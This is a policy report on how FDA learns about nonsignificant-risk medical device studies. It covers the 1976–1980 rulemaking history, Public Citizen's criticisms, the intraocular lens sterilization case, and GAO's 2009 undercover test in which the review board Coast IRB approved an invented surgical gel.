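| The sponsor recalls the device | Low | Up to 30 working days after the request to return or repair it |
| FDA inspects a board, sponsor or investigator | Low for any one study | Often after the study has ended |
| The sponsor files a later application | High if the application relies on the study, otherwise low | Months or years after the study |
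| A subject, employee or competitor complains | Unpredictable, probably low | At any time, usually after a problem |

A board's finding of significant risk is the only mandatory report likely to reach FDA before anyone uses the device on a subject. But that report depends on the board spotting a problem that the sponsor missed or played down.

The requirement to report unanticipated adverse effects does not depend on the board's judgment, and the deadlines are short. However, the definition covers only serious problems whose nature, severity or frequency the study plan did not identify. If the plan lists a serious infection as a rare complication and one subject gets it, the sponsor may not have to tell FDA. The investigator must also suspect that the device was involved, which is easier after a burn than after a misleading test result, when the patient's decline may look like the ordinary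 course of the disease.

A small study of a harmful device may also produce no injury reports by chance. If a device seriously harms 1 subject in 100, about 60% of studies with 50 subjects (0.99^50) would have no serious injury to report, even if every investigator and sponsor followed the rules.

The rule on returned devices requires the sponsor to notify FDA of "any request" that an investigator return, repair or dispose of units. Taken literally, that includes a request to send back leftover units when a study ends, so the rule could reveal many more studies to FDA. But in a 2019 notice, FDA gave a device recall as its example of when such reports are due, which suggests that it has defects in mind.

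An inspector can ask for the sponsor's file or read the board's records, but FDA inspects only a small share of boards and study sites in any year. It is also less likely to inspect a site whose data are not used to support an application.

FDA learns about companies' nonsignificant-risk studies most dependably through later applications. A sponsor that runs a small nonsignificant-risk study and then proposes a larger significant-risk one must report all earlier clinical testing of the device, including studies that didn't follow the rules. For each earlier study in the United States, it must state whether the study followed the rules and, if not, why. FDA expects 504 such statements about studies in the United States each year. A marketing application can also reveal an earlier study, but most premarket notifications contain no clinical data, and many academic studies never lead to a product.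 FDA usually reads about an earlier study only after its subjects have taken the risk.

FDA can receive complaints at any stage. Subjects may know that FDA has a role, because consent forms must mention that it may inspect the records, but few are likely to know that a study has a risk category. If they complain to the sponsor instead, the sponsor must record the complaint but has no general duty to forward it to FDA.

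FDA's paperwork estimates do not provide a useful count of reports on nonsignificant-risk studies. The estimate was 10 a year in FDA's *Agency information collection activities*, published in 2000, and 1 in a 2022 Federal Register notice. The latest estimate is also 1, for a report "to third parties." FDA also enters 1 for waivers and other rare events, so the number is probably a placeholder.

### What trial registration adds

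ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal registry of clinical studies, is another way to find device studies. The Priority Review's *FDA draft would require IDE applications for device trials to come in* (2026) counted 3,932 recruiting studies of FDA-regulated devices there in November 2026. Of these, 986 involved a device that FDA had not approved or cleared.

The registry entries behind those counts list the device's regulatory status but not the study's risk category. FDA could use them to look for studies that should have had an application, but it would have to compare each entry with its confidential files and then read the protocol. Registration rules exclude small feasibility studies, and details of an unapproved device's trial can stay private until FDA approves or clears the device. The registry is therefore least complete for early studies of new devices, when the risks are least familiar.

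Subtracting IDE applications from the 986 open studies also doesn't give the number of nonsignificant-risk studies, because the 986 were open at one moment, while FDA counts about 288 applications a year. If each application led to one registered study that recruited for three years, 864 of those studies would be open at any time, leaving 122 others. If recruitment took one year, 698 would be left. Some applications also concern new uses of marketed devices, which would change the answer.

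### Applications, review times and requests for a determination

The estimate of 288 applications a year is close to the 300 that FDA gave in 2000. FDA also expects 4,120 follow-up supplements and reports a year. It assigns the equivalent of 87 full-time employees to IDE reviews at an annual cost of about $31.5 million, or roughly $7,000 for each application, supplement or report. For comparison, the agency's device center received 21,780 submissions of all kinds in 2025, according to FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025).

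The average time to an FDA decision on an IDE fell from 442 days in 2011 to 30 days in 2015, according to MassDevice's *FDA IDE review times reduced by nearly a year*. The National Law Review describes the 2015 figure as the median time to full approval. It also reports that 73.5% of studies received full approval within two rounds of review in fiscal year 2015, up from 14.8% in 2011.

Those figures are now over ten years old. FDA intends to decide every electronic IDE application within 30 days, but it may disapprove an application, and the sponsor then has to revise and resubmit it. The device center's 2025 annual report mentions resource challenges and staffing changes. According to the report, the center is on track to meet its main review goals, but the goals it lists cover marketing applications and pre-submissions, not IDEs.

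Requests for a formal risk determination are harder to count. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026) estimates that the device center receives 6,600 Q-Submissions a year, but gives no separate figure for risk determinations, which are one of several types. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) has sections on IDEs and pre-submissions, but none on risk determinations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often sponsors request a determination, or how often FDA disagrees with the category they expected.

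### The incentive to choose the lower category

An application takes up a sponsor's staff time and delays the study. FDA estimates that preparing one takes 80 hours, or $14,080 at its rate of $176 an hour for a regulatory specialist. This is probably too low, because FDA used the same 80 hours in 2000 and now allows more time than that for a Q-Submission, which is often a simpler document. The estimate also covers only paperwork, not any extra laboratory or animal tests that FDA might want to see.

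In MD+DI's *Getting IDE Approval Is Now Quicker than Ever*, FDA officials acknowledged that waits of a year or more for IDE approval had once been common and had helped drive developers to seek approval in other countries. The same delays would have given sponsors a reason to favor the nonsignificant-risk category in borderline cases, though the officials did not report that this happened.

Breaking the IDE rules is a prohibited act under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A court can halt a study, and a first offense can bring up to a year in prison even without intent to defraud. FDA can also seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. It can disqualify an investigator, but only for repeated or deliberate violations, so one honest mistake about risk is not enough. It can also stop a review board from approving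 new studies and disqualify a board that repeatedly breaks the rules.

A board's agreement that a device does not pose significant risk does not fully protect the sponsor. The abbreviated path is open only to a device "other than a significant risk device," so a literal reading suggests that a misclassified study never had an exemption. But the board's approval is good evidence that the sponsor acted honestly, which makes a harsh penalty less likely.

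A sponsor's financial incentive to misclassify a study depends on the cost of applying, including delay (C), the chance that FDA discovers the wrong classification (p), and the sponsor's loss if it does (L). A sponsor that cared only about money would gain from misclassifying whenever C is greater than p × L.

Suppose each day of delay costs a company $10,000. A 30-day review then costs $300,000, and paperwork brings C to about $314,000. If FDA has a 2% chance of discovering the error, the loss would have to exceed $15.7 million to deter the company, far more than the civil penalty cap. If the company will later submit the study to FDA and the chance of discovery is 90%, a loss of about $350,000 is enough. Repeating a clinical trial could easily cost more than that.

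The probabilities are invented, but the contrast between the two companies is realistic. Sponsors that will need FDA's approval later have good reason to get the category right at the start. An academic team that only wants to publish, or a company whose early prototype will never appear in an application, has much less incentive. Faster reviews help in both cases, because a 442-day wait would have cost $4.4 million at the same daily rate. Most sponsors also care about their subjects, their reputations and the risk of a lawsuit. The more common danger may be a sponsor that sincerely believes in its device and has little reason to question a convenient answer.

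### The October 2026 draft guidance

On October 28, 2026, FDA announced draft guidance that would require sponsors to submit IDE applications through eSTAR, an interactive PDF form in which the documents required depend on the sponsor's earlier answers. Sponsors can already use the form voluntarily. The Priority Review reports that the requirement would cover original applications, supplements, amendments and most formal replies to FDA's questions. IDE reports would be exempt, as adverse event reports already are. FDA does not intend to grant waivers, and it would not treat an application in another format as received. The agency is accepting comments until December 28, 2026. Sponsors would have at least a year to switch after FDA issues the final guidance.

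The draft would not change what FDA learns about nonsignificant-risk studies, because their sponsors would still not have to file an application. Applicants are asked on the form to confirm that the study is significant-risk, which might help a sponsor notice that it is about to apply unnecessarily. But a sponsor that has wrongly classified its study as nonsignificant-risk would never open the form.

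The draft could slightly weaken the incentive to avoid IDE applications by making them quicker to prepare. FDA estimates that a Q-Submission takes 69 hours to prepare with eSTAR, about half the time it takes without it, and the saving for IDE applications could be similar. The wait for FDA's decision would stay the same.

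## How sponsors and review boards were given the decision, 1976 to 1980

Congress told FDA to write rules for device studies within 120 days of passing the 1976 law. FDA took more than three and a half years and published three versions. In August 1976, it proposed to use a device's class to decide which studies needed a full application. In May 1978, it proposed that the sponsor judge the risk of each study, that a review board check the judgment, and that FDA receive at least a short notice of every regulated study. The final rule of January 1980 kept the roles of the sponsor and the board but dropped the notice requirement.

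### The 1976 proposal and the response to it

Under the proposal of August 20, 1976, a sponsor would have needed a full application for any clinical test of a Class III device, however small the risk to subjects, and so would not have had to judge that risk. Public Citizen (1978), a consumer advocacy organization, praised this as a clear rule that protected subjects and saved everyone the work of assessing risk for these devices. Its Health Research Group later attacked FDA's revisions.

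FDA received 190 comments on the proposal. Many came from industry, academic researchers and private practitioners, and none came from groups representing consumers or patients. Many commenters feared that FDA had put protecting public health so far ahead of discovery that the development of new devices would be "effectively stifled." Some called it unreasonable to require a full submission for every study regardless of risk, and asked for a simplified notice instead. Several argued that FDA should exempt Class I and Class II devices because they are inherently low-risk.

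Others wanted review boards to take over parts of FDA's work. They argued that FDA did not need to see the investigators' credentials or the device's labels if a board was reviewing the study. Some thought the board alone should decide whether the consent form was good enough.

FDA accepted the complaint about full submissions but refused to exempt Class I and Class II devices. It reasoned that a device's class is a poor guide to a study's risk, because a study can use an ordinary device in a dangerous way. The same reasoning counted against FDA's own proposal, because a Class III device might present little or no risk in a well-designed study with limited goals.

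This argument was sound, and the present rule still depends on it. Device class would also have been an unreliable way to decide which implant studies needed an application. In November 1978, FDA proposed to put implanted spinal cord stimulators in Class II, outside the group for which the 1976 proposal automatically required one. But anyone can look up a device's class once FDA has assigned it, whereas someone has to judge the risk of a study. FDA had the sponsor make that judgment first, subject to review by the board and FDA.

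### Vital devices and substantial risk

FDA published its second version on May 12, 1978, and called it a "tentative final" rule. It had the legal status of a proposal and let the public comment again. The draft sorted studies by whether the device was "vital" and whether the risk was "substantial."

A device was vital if it sustained life, was surgically implanted, supplied diagnostic information vital to the subject's care, or could cause permanent injury if it failed. A substantial risk was a risk of death, disfigurement, permanent injury, inability to work, an operation, or a longer hospital stay. The least serious substantial risk was moderate discomfort combined with a need for extensive outpatient care, and all other risks were low.

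A study needed a full application if the device was vital and the risk was substantial. If only one of these was true, the sponsor could send FDA a shorter notification and wait 30 days. For a low-risk study of a nonvital device, the sponsor also had to send a notification but could start as soon as FDA's letter of receipt arrived, unless the letter asked for an application.

Suppose a company wanted to test a new dressing on minor surgical wounds. The dressing might slow healing and keep a patient in the hospital a few extra days, but its failure would not cause permanent injury. The device would be nonvital and the risk substantial, so the company would notify FDA and wait 30 days.

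The notification described the device, summarized the investigational plan, and named the investigators and the places where they would work. It also included a statement signed by the chairman of each review board that the board had approved the study, along with the board's assessment of whether the device was vital and how much risk subjects faced. FDA expected this to be enough for either the board or the agency to correct a sponsor's mistake. If FDA disagreed with the sponsor and the board, it could tell the sponsor to postpone or suspend the study and file a full application.

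FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, wrote that a board could not "lawfully or practically substitute for the regulatory functions of FDA." He said the agency needed the opportunity to examine investigators' qualifications, consent forms and labels. But the notification for studies on the shorter route did not have to include the consent forms or labels, so for those studies FDA had already given up part of the review it called necessary.

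In a proposal on standards for review boards from the same period, FDA said it valued the boards because their members know local conditions, the investigators and the groups from which subjects come. It also thought they were independent of competing interests and could watch over a study as it continued. These are good reasons to ask a local board whether a particular hospital should run a study, but weaker reasons to ask it how dangerous a device is, because that evidence may come from a laboratory or from patients in another state.

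The National Institutes of Health asked FDA to include probability in the definition of risk. FDA declined because for many studies nobody had the data to estimate it. Where data did exist, the agency agreed that a sponsor or board could consider whether a harm was certain, frequent, infrequent or rare. But in its explanation FDA said both that a study had substantial risk if any of the listed harms "could occur" and that a study was low-risk if none of them was a likely, foreseeable consequence. A study with a rare but foreseeable risk of death would have substantial risk under the first statement and arguably be low-risk under the second. The present definition also does not specify how likely a harm must be.

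Another commenter asked for a list of exempt products. FDA refused because a product that is safe in its approved use might be far more dangerous in a study, and because products of the same type differed too much.

### What Public Citizen predicted

In comments sent to FDA on December 14, 1978, Public Citizen's Health Research Group called the 1978 draft a "dramatic retreat" and blamed the one-sided response to the 1976 proposal. The group accepted quicker review for experiments with minimal risk, but objected that a study with a substantial risk, or one with a vital device, could go ahead on a notification that gave FDA too little information.

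Public Citizen argued that the draft relied too much on the review boards' assessments of risk and did not give FDA the data to make an independent judgment. Under the draft, a board had to report its conclusion but not its reasoning. Public Citizen wanted each board to explain its assessment, summarize the evidence, describe each element of the risk and send FDA any written dissent by its members. It also wanted FDA to receive the consent forms, reports of earlier investigations, and details of how the manufacturer made, processed and packed the device.

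Public Citizen was right that a conclusion alone would hide a board's mistakes, because FDA would have had little reason to request the full plan if the sponsor and the board both reported that the risk was low. But the group overstated how little FDA would learn about the device. Another section of the draft required the summary of the plan to cover the device's important components, how it worked, the choice of patients, and the justification for starting the study. The objection was stronger on manufacturing and sterilization, which the summary did not have to cover.

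Public Citizen also noticed that the notification did not require a sponsor to report that another board had rejected or stopped a similar study. FDA had put a version of this requirement into the full application, although one commenter had objected that it was irrelevant. Without the requirement in the notification, a sponsor could take a rejected study to a second board and send FDA only the second board's approval. The present rules leave a similar gap between boards.

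The 1976 proposal would have covered virtually all custom devices, which a clinician orders or makes for a particular patient or for the special needs of their own practice. The 1978 draft exempted many of them. Public Citizen called this the "Super Coil" exemption, after a device that Harvey Karman invented and used in 1972 to induce abortions in women three to six months pregnant. Nobody had tested it properly for safety, and 60 percent of one group of patients had complications.

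FDA's exemption did not apply if the clinician was using the device in a study of its safety or effectiveness. Public Citizen replied that anyone who starts using a new device is finding out whether it works, whatever the clinician calls it. It also complained that the draft did not specify who would decide whether a device met the conditions. If the inventor decided, no independent person would check the decision.

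Public Citizen (1978) sent the comments to Kennedy with a letter that accused FDA of abdicating its responsibility to review experiments. In a separate letter the same day, Public Citizen (1978) asked Representative Henry Waxman to arrange oversight hearings. It told both men that David Link, the director of FDA's device bureau, was reportedly preparing to weaken the rules further.

### The Medical Workshop lenses

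Public Citizen cited an incident involving intraocular lenses as evidence against relying on boards. Surgeons implant these plastic lenses in the eye to replace natural lenses, most often ones clouded by cataracts, and by 1978 they were implanting tens of thousands a year. In November 1977 FDA had issued separate rules for studies of the lenses, so they were the only devices with an exemption procedure already in operation.

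In early 1978, Medical Workshop USA, an importer of foreign-made lenses, applied to FDA for an exemption. FDA's guidelines favored sterilizing lenses with ethylene oxide gas, the most widely accepted method. Medical Workshop's protocol instead used a liquid chemical, sodium hydroxide, which did not give adequate assurance that the lenses would be sterile.

The liquid method had already played a part in contamination outbreaks involving lenses from Luminex International in 1976 and Copeland Intra-Lenses in 1977. Many patients suffered serious vision loss, and surgeons had to remove the eye in at least five cases.

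The boards responsible for Medical Workshop's study apparently did not know about these outbreaks, and nobody had told them about FDA's guidelines. They accepted the protocol, but FDA's device bureau disapproved the application. Medical Workshop then wrote another unacceptable protocol, and the boards approved that too. According to Public Citizen, only the several layers of review kept the lenses out of the eyes of possibly thousands of subjects.

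The case is good evidence that boards can miss a serious danger when others hold the relevant information. A board at one hospital had no obvious way to learn about infections among patients who used another company's product. FDA had seen the problem in several companies' products and could recognize it in a new application. FDA valued boards' local knowledge of the surgeons and the clinic, but that knowledge would not have helped in this case.

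The incident is weaker evidence about the boards' judgment. If FDA had sent its guidelines and a short account of the outbreaks to every board that reviewed lens studies, the boards might have rejected the first protocol. Their approval of the second is harder to excuse, because FDA had already disapproved the study, but Public Citizen did not report whether Medical Workshop told the boards about the disapproval or the reasons for it. The whole account also comes from an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules and chose this incident from a field with more than a thousand active boards, so it cannot show how often boards made such mistakes.

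The incident also did not involve the decision that FDA was about to give to boards, because the lens study already needed FDA's approval and nobody had asked the boards to decide whether it did. The 1978 draft would still have required a full application if the sponsor and the boards had classified the study correctly, because an implanted lens is a vital device and an infection that destroys an eye is a substantial risk. Under the 1980 definition, the study would also have gone to FDA.

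The boards' ignorance would have been dangerous if it had affected the classification. If Medical Workshop had described its lens as low-risk because surgeons had implanted similar lenses many times, and the boards had agreed because they did not know about the outbreaks, FDA would have received a notification under the 1978 draft and had 30 days to object. The notification did not have to mention the sterilization method, but FDA could have asked about it, and its staff probably would have done so on seeing the word "lens" after the earlier outbreaks. Under the 1980 rule, FDA would not have received a notification.

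### The 1980 rule

FDA published the final rule on January 18, 1980, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). It replaced the separate questions about vital devices and substantial risk with a single test for significant risk. The table compares how the two versions would have treated the same study, assuming that a "substantial" risk in 1978 would have counted as "serious" in 1980.

| Device and risk, in the terms of 1978 | 1978 draft | 1980 rule |
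|---|---|---|
| Vital device, substantial risk | Full application to FDA | Full application to FDA |
| Nonvital device, substantial risk | Notification and a 30-day wait | Full application to FDA |
| Vital device, low risk | Notification and a 30-day wait | Board approval, no notice to FDA |
| Nonvital device, low risk | Notification, with a start on FDA's letter of receipt | Board approval, no notice to FDA |

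The final rule was stricter than the draft for dangerous studies of nonvital devices and looser for low-risk studies. Public Citizen had urged FDA to drop the notification unless the agency tightened it, and FDA dropped it. Dangerous studies of nonvital devices now required a full application, as the group preferred. But FDA would receive no information about low-risk studies of vital devices, and Public Citizen had already considered the amount required by the draft too little.

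The assumption behind the table does not always hold. The 1978 draft listed the harms that made a risk substantial, including a longer hospital stay. The 1980 definition has no list and refers only to a "potential for serious risk." The company with the new wound dressing could argue that a few extra days in the hospital are not serious, and a board might agree. Its study would then have moved from a notification and a 30-day wait to no contact with FDA. Sponsors and boards applied the broader wording for about six years before FDA issued guidance with examples in June 1986.

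The 1978 draft also suggests why the present definition mentions implants, life support and important diagnostic uses, even though listing them is logically redundant. They closely match the draft's categories of vital device, which helped determine whether a dangerous study needed a full application or a notification. In 1980, FDA kept the categories but required a full application for every significant-risk study, so they no longer affected which filing was needed.

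The rule's text shows that FDA removed the notification but does not give the reason. Industry's complaints about paperwork may explain the change. FDA also changed the rule's stated purpose to be closer to what researchers wanted. In 1978, it declined a commenter's request to add scientific freedom to that statement, but the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations includes the 1976 law's aim of freedom for investigators.

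The case for dropping the notice was reasonable. A sponsor would have had to send three copies of every notification by registered mail or by hand, and FDA would have had to acknowledge each one, even though many would have concerned studies that posed little danger. A study of a nonvital device could also have started before anyone at FDA had read the notice carefully. An agency with too few reviewers might have filed most of the notices unread, while sponsors and boards assumed that FDA had checked their work.

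Even unread notices would still have given FDA a list of the studies. It could have picked 200 at random each year, requested the full protocols and checked each study's risk category. If it had found 6 misclassified studies, it could have estimated an error rate of 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%. Without a list, no one can draw such a sample, which is a major reason the error rate is unknown today.

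The legal basis for dropping the notice was also open to question. In 1978, Public Citizen had argued in relation to custom devices that FDA had the power to vary the conditions for an exemption but not to abolish them. The argument applies at least as well to the 1980 rule, because FDA met the law's requirement for an application by treating low-risk studies as if they had one.

The rule took effect in July 1980. Some sponsors were already studying devices under FDA's rules for investigational drugs, and they had 90 days from July 16 to move to the new system. The eCFR still contains the instructions for these sponsors. If the device was not significant-risk, the sponsor could continue under the abbreviated requirements, and FDA might no longer routinely receive information about a study it had been overseeing. FDA completed its agency-wide standards for review boards in January 1981, about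 six months after the boards took on their new role.

In September 1981, FDA asked whether boards should also take over more of the review of early drug trials (FDA, 1981). The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association had petitioned the agency to have some of those trials reviewed only by boards. FDA cited the new device rule as an example of reduced federal review. It asked whether boards could judge scientific merit and safety more thoroughly than the rules then required, whether they could get advice from specialists such as toxicologists, and whether they had enough time and money. It also asked about their legal liability.

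FDA's questions concerned drugs, but boards also need expertise and time to judge the risk of a device, and they had been doing so for more than a year. FDA promised to evaluate its experience with nonsignificant-risk devices carefully before it decided, but it had little experience to evaluate because sponsors did not have to tell it about studies of those devices. FDA also cited research in which scientists give people small amounts of radioactive material to study how the body works. It had kept more control over that research. A research committee reviewed the studies in place of FDA, but the rules limited the dose and required reports.

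## An undercover test of review boards with an invented device

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, invented a surgical gel and asked three independent review boards to approve a study of it on patients. One board approved the study. A House subcommittee had requested the test after learning that a board had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. Kutz, the GAO official in charge, described the test to the subcommittee on March 26, 2009, in written testimony titled *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009). The hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), names the boards and gives much of the detail.

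### The gel and its sponsor

GAO's gel, which it called Adhesiabloc, was supposed to reduce adhesions, the bands of scar tissue that can form between organs after surgery. Under the protocol, an assistant would put a liter of it into a woman's abdomen at the end of an operation, while the surgeon was out of the room. Doctors would operate again about 20 weeks later to see the result. The gel was 2.5% propylene glycol, a common solvent, and the protocol did not identify the other 97.5%.

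The investigators had no medical expertise. They took the format of a real protocol from FDA's website and made up the ingredients. Kutz reported that the gel matched several of the significant-risk examples in FDA's guidance. Joanne Less, who represented FDA at the hearing, agreed that the guidance lists this type of product as significant-risk.

The sponsor was also fictitious. Coast IRB's *Clinical Trial Fraud Detected by IRB* (2009) identifies it as Device Med Systems of Clifton, Virginia, which had a website, a mailbox and a cell phone number. Its lead researcher had an invented résumé and a counterfeit Virginia medical license dated 1990. Virginia doctors must renew their licenses every two years, so even a genuine license with that date would have expired long before the test.

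GAO searched online for independent boards and chose Coast, Fox and Argus because their paperwork was relatively light. Coast also attracted the investigators with a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, that invited researchers to "coast through your next study." GAO openly told the boards by e-mail that the company was shopping for one. All three boards received the same protocol, but Kutz testified that GAO gave a 510(k) number to only one of them. That board was Coast, and GAO told it that FDA had already cleared the gel for sale as substantially equivalent to a product on the market.

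### How the boards responded

| Board | What it asked about | Outcome | Risk determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | A consent form that a fifth-grader could read | Approved, 7 to 0 | None; the board considered it unnecessary |
| Fox | Results of the animal tests; sterility and consistency of the gel | Staff did not send the protocol to the board | None reported |
| Argus | Who made the gel, where surgery would take place, who would take biopsies | Rejected unanimously, according to a member | None reported |

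GAO withdrew the protocol from Fox and Argus because its investigators could not answer the boards' questions. When GAO interviewed the boards afterward, a Fox employee called the protocol "junk," and an Argus member called it the riskiest thing the board had ever seen. Hindsight may have made those remarks harsher, but both boards had already asked in writing for the missing information. Both turned down a dangerous study, but neither questioned the résumé or the license or noticed that the sponsor was a fraud.

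Coast gave its first approval on October 30, 2008 and its final approval a week later, after GAO simplified the consent form. Nobody at Coast asked to see the animal tests, although five of the seven board members had medical backgrounds. The main reviewer, an obstetrician-gynecologist who was familiar with propylene glycol, told the others that the gel was "probably very safe." The board's chair later told the subcommittee that she had relied on this recommendation and had not read the full protocol.

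### The risk determination that Coast skipped

Coast's board never decided whether the gel posed a significant risk. It recorded in its minutes that a "risk assessment is not required," because it accepted the claim that FDA had cleared the device. Fox and Argus both thought the study was unsafe, but there is no evidence that either made a formal finding of significant risk, which is a separate decision from refusing to approve a study.

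If the clearance had been genuine, Coast might have been right, because a study of a marketed device in its labeled use is exempt. But nobody at the hearing suggested that Coast had compared the study with any labeling. The protocol's title described a pilot study of safety and efficacy, which is odd for a product already on sale for the same purpose. Less also testified that this type of product could not go through the 510(k) process. A board that knew the device rules well would have had reason to doubt the claimed clearance even before searching FDA's online database, which showed no clearance.

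One of Coast's doctors questioned whether FDA had approved the gel. According to Representative Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, nobody followed up on the question, and the doctor told colleagues by e-mail that a lack of FDA approval would not change the recommendation. The false clearance therefore explains why Coast skipped the risk determination, but probably not why it approved the study.

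Kutz testified that GAO's investigators had called the gel significant-risk and never low-risk, although his written account of what the boards received does not mention this. The investigators avoided the risk determination by making it look unnecessary, which may be easier for a dishonest sponsor than arguing that a study is nonsignificant-risk. GAO did not test the usual situation, in which a sponsor makes that argument and a board must agree or disagree.

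Less did not think the result cast doubt on the whole system, because a real sponsor would have needed FDA's approval as well as Coast's. But Less acknowledged that FDA would not necessarily know if a sponsor failed to report a board's finding of significant risk. A sponsor that had lied about having FDA's clearance was also unlikely to apply to FDA for permission to run the study, so in practice the review board would have been the last check before the gel reached a patient.

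### GAO's own review board

GAO also invented a review board, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, and advertised it online and in newspapers with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company asked the board to approve a clinic as a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies inquired. Stupak said a research coordinator had chosen the board for its low price and quick turnaround. GAO declined the work and destroyed the documents. It could have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and did not involve a product that FDA regulates.

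The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the invented board and approved an "assurance" for the invented device company. An assurance is an institution's promise to follow federal research rules, and is required before it can receive federal research money. HHS had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and they did not check whether the information was true. HHS officials said that a false applicant would probably be caught when it applied for funding. GAO never applied for funding, so it did not test this. One of the boards that turned down the gel said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company seem credible.

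Kutz pointed out that GAO could have used its own board to approve its own gel. This possibility weakens the device rules more fundamentally than Coast's carelessness does, because a sponsor that secretly controls a board controls both the first judgment of risk and the check on it. FDA can enforce its rule on conflicts of interest only against boards it knows about, and in March 2009 it had no complete list of the boards that reviewed drug and device studies.

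### One approval from three boards

The test shows that a board can approve a study after accepting false documents, but the fraud explains only part of Coast's failure. A counterfeit license might fool a careful reader, but GAO's documents did not hide the missing ingredients or the lack of animal data. An honest but careless sponsor could have submitted the same protocol, so the result is also relevant to studies that involve no deception.

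Coast is harder to compare with the other two boards, because only Coast appears to have received the false clearance. Fox and Argus might have asked fewer questions if they had believed FDA had already examined the gel. Their concerns about who would perform the procedures and where would still have applied.

The test cannot show how often boards make this mistake. Even if GAO had picked the three boards at random, one approval would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But GAO picked boards with light paperwork, which probably made an approval more likely, and it did not test any university or hospital boards. Kutz told the subcommittee he couldn't say whether the results were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg." Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, reasonably asked why GAO had not tested 40 or 50 boards. If a third of 50 randomly chosen boards had approved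 the gel, the plausible range would have narrowed to roughly 20% to 50%.

A low error rate among boards would not be much protection against a sponsor willing to try several of them. Suppose that 5% of boards would approve a dangerous study, and that each board decides independently. A sponsor that tried 10 boards would have about a 40% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95^10), and one that tried 20 would have a 64% chance. At the $1,300 value on Coast's coupon, 10 reviews would cost $13,000. A sponsor that looked for fast boards with light paperwork, as GAO did, could expect better odds.

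### Coast's defense and closure

The subcommittee wrote to Coast on February 23, 2009 to request its records on the study. Coast's staff then took only a few hours to find that the company behind the study did not exist. On March 6 Coast withdrew its approval, and it announced that it had discovered a fraud and reported it to the Justice Department. In a statement published by Applied Clinical Trials, Coast accused GAO of mail and wire fraud.

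At the hearing, Dueber called the test illegal and said it had cost Coast more than $100,000. He argued that FDA's rules did not require a board to verify a doctor's license or a device's clearance, and that no sponsor had ever deceived Coast before. He also presented a toxicology report, completed the day before, that found no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. But GAO had never decided what most of the gel was, so no toxicologist could have assessed all of it, and nobody can say how dangerous it would have been. Coast's mistake was to approve the gel without asking what it was made of.

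Representative Edward Markey said Coast's own records showed that it had approved all 356 protocols listed over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Dueber disputed the total and thought the figures might come from an internal audit. Boards often ask for changes before they approve a study, so a high approval rate does not prove careless review. The members' near-total agreement is more worrying, especially because the chair had voted for at least one protocol without reading all of it.

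FDA had inspected Coast four times before the test. After the most recent inspection, in July 2007, FDA sent its *Warning Letter* (2008) the following March about Coast's misuse of expedited review. Coast submitted a plan to correct the problem and approved GAO's gel less than eight months after the letter.

FDA sent a second warning letter on April 14, 2009. Its *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists five violations, including Coast's failure to determine whether the device rules applied and to make a risk determination. Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new subjects into its existing ones. It oversaw about 300 active studies, run by some 3,000 investigators. FDA had no specific knowledge that subjects in any of them lacked adequate protection.

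By then Coast had admitted that "We were mistaken," as ProPublica quoted it. It replaced its chair, listed 12 improvements and began a 30-day internal audit, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Coast IRB suspends ops following GAO probe* (2009). But customers were already leaving, and within days Coast told its employees that it would end all its projects, The Scientist's *Troubled IRB closes shop* (2009) reported. It planned to transfer its trials to other accredited boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009). FDA had not ordered it to close. Although the first warning letter was public, sponsors had kept using Coast after it, and some left only after the hearing and the second letter.

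### Whether sponsors must disclose a refusal

FDA had considered the problem of shopping before GAO's test. In 2002 it asked for comments on a possible rule requiring sponsors and investigators to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in January 2006, after receiving 55 comments. Less said FDA had found little evidence of shopping and that sponsors often have legitimate reasons to approach several boards, such as starting a study sooner. In a trial with 40 sites, sharing every review could overwhelm the boards, which would also struggle to judge the merit of decisions by boards they did not know.

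The concern about paperwork was reasonable, but FDA could have addressed it by requiring disclosure of only refusals. The lack of evidence of shopping is a less persuasive objection, because a sponsor that does it has no reason to report it and a board may never learn that another has refused the same study. Dueber told the subcommittee that shopping was a problem and suggested a shared database of submissions. Yet Coast's coupon had encouraged customers to compare its review with another board's, and promised to destroy its files on the study if they chose the other board.

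Two months before the hearing, FDA issued a rule requiring every board that reviews studies of FDA-regulated products to register. The rule, which was the main change to take effect after the hearing, has applied since July 14, 2009. It gives FDA a list from which to choose boards for inspection, but GAO had already shown that an invented board could register. Representative Joe Barton doubted that the rule would have made much difference.

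FDA's device rules still do not require a sponsor to tell one board that another has refused its study. A sponsor must report a withdrawn approval or a finding of significant risk, but probably neither report would have been due here. Fox and Argus had never approved the study, so they had no approval to withdraw, and neither is known to have made a formal finding of significant risk. A real company in GAO's position could probably have accepted Coast's approval without having to report the other boards' objections to anyone, although it would still have broken the law by starting the study without FDA's permission.

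## What audits, inspections and studies of review boards show

GAO's undercover test covered three boards and one invented study. Government auditors and inspectors have reviewed many more boards since the 1990s, but they have mostly examined how boards work in general. Little of their evidence concerns the choice between significant and nonsignificant risk.

### Ten boards and one bone implant

In the mid-1990s Bruce Burlington, the director of FDA's device center, asked the HHS Office of Inspector General to find out whether manufacturers were using the IDE rules to sell unapproved devices. He wanted data on significant-risk, nonsignificant-risk and exempt studies. But the office's *Investigational Devices* (1995) examined four devices chosen from FDA's database of IDE applications, so it provided little information about how sponsors run studies without applying to FDA.

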